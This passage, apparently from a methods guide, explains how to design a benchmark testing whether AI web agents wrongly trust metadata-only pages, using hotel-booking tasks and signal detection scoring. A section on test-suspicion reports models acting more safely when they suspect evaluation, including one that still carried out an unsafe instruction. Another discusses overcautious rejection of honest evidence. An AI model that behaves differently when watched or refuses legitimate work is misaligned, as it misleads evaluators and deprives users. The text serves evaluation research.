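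4. *Write the first-hand pages.* Make two versions of each hotel, one with steps and one without, and write inspection notes for both. Give the same model the notes and ask for a page about each version. In runs with a first-hand page, the hotel matches that page. In all other runs, the coin decides which version is real.

The same model should write both the first-hand pages and the pages about content it never saw, so that an agent can't succeed by rejecting all machine-written text. The pages should also have the same length, layout and web domain. According to *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026), agents favour some items because of their source, and *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) found that the form of evidence can influence a model more than the amount. If the first-hand pages were longer or better written, the test might measure a preference for those qualities instead of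 skepticism.

Researchers can test how much style matters by itself by rewriting a page truthfully, as *SafeGEO* (2026) does with product pages as a control. With Gemma 4 31B, the target product reached the top three in 3.2% of cases with no rewrite, 3.4% after the truthful rewrite, and 75–81% after the misleading rewrites, so rewriting alone explained almost none of the increase.

The matched pages must still differ in a way that a careful agent could find. For example, the first-hand page could mention a stuffed pike above the reception desk, and a separate page of photo captions could confirm it. The empty page would mention something equally unusual that the captions don't support. The captions shouldn't mention the entrance. Without such a clue, no agent could tell the two kinds of page apart, so a poor score wouldn't show a lack of skepticism. A few people should try the tasks first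 to check that the clue is usable.

A simple program given only the pages' words should not be able to tell the two kinds of page apart. Dong and colleagues ran a similar check on their own questions, and a program trained on the wording did no better than chance on situations with tools that were not in its training data.

The agent also needs a way to find out the truth, such as a tool for contacting the hotel. The payoffs should make the best action depend on the evidence. Suppose a correct booking is worth €40, arriving to find steps costs €80 and contacting the hotel costs €10. One in ten first-hand pages should contain a mistake, the same error rate as before. The table shows the expected value of each action for an agent that recognises which kind of page it has.

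| What the agent finds | Belief in a step-free entrance | Book at once | Contact the hotel first | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No page | 0.5 | −€20 | **€10** | €0 |
| One empty page saying yes | 0.5 | −€20 | **€10** | €0 |
| Three empty pages saying yes | 0.5 | −€20 | **€10** | €0 |
| A first-hand yes | 0.9 | **€28** | €26 | €0 |
| A first-hand no | 0.1 | −€68 | −€6 | **€0** |

The user's request should state these costs, since the agent might otherwise reasonably assume different ones. The agent does every task under all five conditions, each time in a new session, for a total of 1,000 runs per agent. The condition with a first-hand no is meant to catch an agent that books whenever a page discusses the entrance in detail. The three empty pages, written by different models, test whether the agent treats agreement among them as confirmation.

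Some extra conditions would help explain a bad result:

- *A vague page* would show whether the agent needs a definite answer before it is misled.
- *An unrelated page of the same length* would show whether extra text alone disrupts the agent. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026), displaying solutions to unrelated problems lowered a model's accuracy by 16 points.
- *A disclosed empty page* would carry a caveat like OpenTrain's note that it worked from an abstract and metadata. Comparing it with the same page without the note would show whether agents use such disclosures.

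### Three agents and 200 tasks

Suppose three agents take the test. The percentages below are invented and show how often each agent books at once, without contacting the hotel.

| Agent | No page | Empty page | First-hand yes | Shift caused by the empty page | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 58% | 82% | 28 points | 0.71 |
| B | 30% | 31% | 33% | 1 point | 0.06 |
| C | 30% | 34% | 80% | 4 points | 1.25 |

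The shift is the booking rate with an empty page minus the booking rate with no page, and it should be zero. All three agents guess too often with no page, but subtracting the no-page rate separates this guessing from the page's effect.

The last column, $d'$ (pronounced "d-prime"), comes from *signal detection theory*, which psychologists developed to study how well people pick out a signal from noise. Here a *hit* is a booking after a first-hand yes, and a *false alarm* is a booking after an empty page. With a hit rate $H$ and a false-alarm rate $F$,

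$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

The function $z$ converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, with 50% at zero. For agent A, $z(0.82)$ is 0.92 and $z(0.58)$ is 0.20. The difference between the unrounded values, $d'$, is 0.71. A $d'$ of zero means that the agent treats empty and first-hand pages alike.

**Agent A** responds to both first-hand and empty pages. A first-hand yes raises its booking rate by 52 points, and an empty yes raises it by more than half as much. Agent A would be risky to use on a web full of metadata-only pages.

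Agent B has the smallest shift and would score best on a test that used only empty pages. But it hardly responds to first-hand pages either, so it isn't judging the sources.

Agent C comes closest to the target because it books much more often after a yes from a first-hand source and only slightly more often after an empty page.

Scoring the agents by accuracy would rank A ahead of C. A decision counts as right if the agent booked a step-free hotel or didn't book one with steps. By this measure, every agent scores 50% on the empty pages. If we ignore the occasional mistakes in first-hand pages, the averages over the empty and first-hand-yes conditions are 66% for A, 65% for C and 41.5% for B.

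The theory also shows what a general warning to be skeptical can achieve. A warning mainly changes the agent's *criterion*, meaning how much evidence it needs before it acts. Dong and colleagues calculate it as

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

The criterion is −0.56 for A, 0.47 for B and −0.21 for C, where a positive value means that the agent is reluctant to act. If a warning lowered A's booking rate after empty pages to 34%, the same as C's, but left its $d'$ at 0.71, A would book after only 62% of first-hand yeses, compared with C's 80%. Encouraging B to act more wouldn't help either, because if it booked after 58% of empty pages, it would book after about 60% of first-hand yeses.

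These calculations assume that a prompt can move the criterion without changing $d'$. *Represented but misread* (2026) found this roughly true in a different judgment task, where attempts to change models' response bias altered $d'$ by 0.14 on average. A more specific instruction, such as checking who visited the hotel, might improve $d'$.

#### How certain are the results?

Chance could account for part of any shift. If the booking rates with no page and with an empty page are $p_0$ and $p_1$, and each comes from $n$ independent tasks, the approximate 95% margin is

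$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n} + \frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}}$$

The margin is about 9 points for both A and C. A's true shift is therefore probably between 19 and 37 points, while C's measured shift of 4 could reflect a true value anywhere from −5 to 13. The test has shown that A is vulnerable, but not that C is immune. Each $d'$ has a margin of about 0.27, which is small enough to separate A from C.

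Because the same hotels appear in every condition, the researcher can reduce the margin of error by comparing each task with itself across conditions. If the empty page makes C book 12 hotels it would otherwise have rejected and reject four it would otherwise have booked, the shift is still 4 points, but the margin falls to about 4. Without this pairing, a margin of 3 points would require about 1,850 tasks.

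The condition with three empty pages needs the same comparison. If A's booking rate rose from 58% with one empty page to 75% with three, A's $d'$ between that condition and a single first-hand yes would fall from 0.71 to 0.24. A would then be trusting three guesses almost as much as one inspection.

### What to look for in the traces

A *trace* is the record of an agent's searches, page visits, tool calls and messages. It can show why an agent didn't book, which the booking rate alone can't. B failed to book after 67% of first-hand yeses. Compared with booking at once, this cost the user €2 per task if B contacted the hotel each time, and €28 if it simply declined.

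A tester can check the agent's browsing trace to see whether it opened the primary source. The trace should show that the agent contacted the hotel before booking. A link in the answer isn't enough to prove this. In a small experiment, Pagadala and colleagues put a page with the answer at the top of an agent's first results, and the agents often didn't open it. Some products, such as the AI browser Comet, don't return a browsing trace, so Gill and colleagues had to check Comet's behaviour by hand. A researcher who hosts the pages can also check the server log.

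One measure of skepticism is how many more searches about the entrance the agent makes after reading a page, compared with the same task under other conditions. If it searches less after an empty page than with no page, the page has made it stop too early. A high count isn't a success in itself. When Pagadala and colleagues returned 20 results per search instead of five, agents found more documents containing the answer, but accuracy rose by only an estimated 0.5 points, which could be chance.

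One test is whether the agent states its uncertainty about the specific claim. "I found no report from anyone who has seen the entrance" should count, but "Please check details before travelling" shouldn't, because it would fit any hotel. Similarly, the marking guide in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) doesn't count a reply as an abstention if the model answers the question without enough caveats. The test should also check what the agent does, since it might state its doubts and book the hotel anyway.

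*Did it ask the user?* An agent should get credit for asking how much the steps matter if the request didn't say, but not for just asking the user to approve the booking. The test needs a simulated user with fixed replies, so that one agent doesn't get more help than another.

Runs that end without an answer need their own category, because counting them as caution would make a broken agent look skeptical. Nemotron, for example, used up its search budget and returned no answer in 19 of 51 runs, even though Pagadala and colleagues had put the decisive passage in its prompt.

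### False rejection and calibration

The *false-rejection rate* is the share of first-hand-yes runs in which the agent declines the hotel or dismisses the page as unreliable. An agent may also fail to book because it can't use the booking tool, even if it isn't skeptical. Setiawan deals with a similar problem by counting unnecessary abstentions only on questions the model had answered correctly with good evidence. The researcher could likewise first give the agent the hotel's own record and keep only the tasks in which it then books correctly.

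Publishing this rate beside the shift would show the downside of a defence. In one of Setiawan's experiments, the models abstained when their answer from the passages conflicted with a confident answer from memory. This reduced answers to misleading questions from 41.6% to 13.3%, but also discarded many correct answers. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) warns that an overly strict filter against promotional text could also penalise small publishers that describe their products honestly.

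A test of whether an agent wrongly rejects first-hand pages would be harder if some of those pages looked plain, such as a template sentence filled in from the hotel's own database or a guest's badly written note. An agent that rejects these but accepts polished pages is judging by style.

*Calibration* is the match between an agent's stated confidence and how often it is right. The researcher can copy each run and ask the copy for the probability of a step-free entrance, so that the question doesn't affect the booking. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) propose a suitable standard in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, which is that a model's confidence should match its chance of being right and change whenever new evidence changes that chance.

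An empty page contains no information, so A's confidence should stay at 50%. Suppose it rises to 75% after an empty yes. The *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth (counted as 1 for step-free and 0 for steps), then rises from 0.25 to 0.31. Lower scores are better, so the page has made A's estimate worse.

Calibration can't replace $d'$. An agent that always said 50% would be perfectly calibrated over equal numbers of first-hand yeses and noes while ignoring every page. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) found a milder case among real models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a lower calibration error than Mistral-7B (0.089 compared with 0.112) but was worse at separating its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

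### What can spoil the test

#### Memorised answers

A test can't show how an agent judges a page if the agent already knows the answer. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports that agents solved many questions in the older benchmark BrowseComp after very few searches, apparently because they were confirming answers they remembered. That cluster of quick solutions disappeared on the newer questions in *LiveBrowseComp*.

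Invented hotels largely avoid this problem, but an agent may still find leaked material from a published test when it searches the web. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes search results that expose a benchmark's name or question numbers, pages that give away context for its questions, and pages that contain the answers. The researcher can easily make leaked answers useless by repeating the coin toss and writing new first-hand pages for each round of testing.

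#### Pages that look like a test

An agent that suspects a test may be more careful than it would be with a real booking. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark that includes robot control, gives some evidence of this. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning showed suspicion of a test and in 39% of the others. The other two open-weight models also behaved unsafely less often in episodes where their reasoning showed suspicion. But those episodes may have differed in other ways, and in at least one, the model guessed that refusal was the "correct" behaviour but still carried out the unsafe instruction.

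An agent could easily become suspicious of two hundred hotels in a region that doesn't exist. Ordinary errands, varied requests and a few supporting pages about local restaurants and buses would help reduce that suspicion. The researcher should also label suspicion in the traces and compare results from runs with and without it. *Trilemma* (2026) has a usable definition of suspicion, which includes calling the situation a test, mentioning a grader and treating the people as fictional. Researchers need another method for models that don't show their reasoning. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, measures whether a model can tell test runs from records of real use when asked.

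#### Judges that share the agent's bias

A judge model that trusts confident pages may also approve an answer based on one. A program can read bookings, contacts and searches from the log, so the main scores here don't need a judge, but deciding whether an agent expressed real uncertainty does. The judge should come from a different model family and use a fixed guide to mark only what the agent wrote, not whether the hotel page was convincing.

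People should recheck a sample of the automatic judge's marks. Gill and colleagues compared their automatic marking with an expert's on 100 judgments and found 82% agreement. A judge that errs 18% of the time could create or hide a shift as small as C's if its errors fall unevenly across conditions.

#### Pages that change, and copies that don't

A live page may change between agents' runs, so the comparison needs pages that the researcher controls. Even then, an agent can receive an outdated copy. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) found that the search services of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI share stored copies of pages between users and largely ignore publishers' instructions about how long to keep them. Answers could reflect an outdated page for anywhere from 30 minutes to more than a day.

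If a researcher replaced the first-hand yes with the first-hand no at the same address, the agent might still receive the yes. Each run should therefore have its own address on the same domain. The order of conditions should be random. The pages should be plain HTML, because none of the services that Chen, Canini and colleagues tested read content that only appears after JavaScript runs. Otherwise an agent could pass the empty-page condition because it never received the page's text.

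#### Scores near the limit

If an agent books after every first-hand yes, its hit rate $H$ is 1 and $z(H)$ is infinite. A standard correction adds 0.5 to the number of bookings and 1 to the number of runs, but the result depends partly on the number of tasks. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), all the models had hit rates near 100%, so differences in $d'$ reflected only their false alarms. To avoid this in the hotel test, the researcher could make the first-hand clues harder to confirm until the best agents sometimes miss them.
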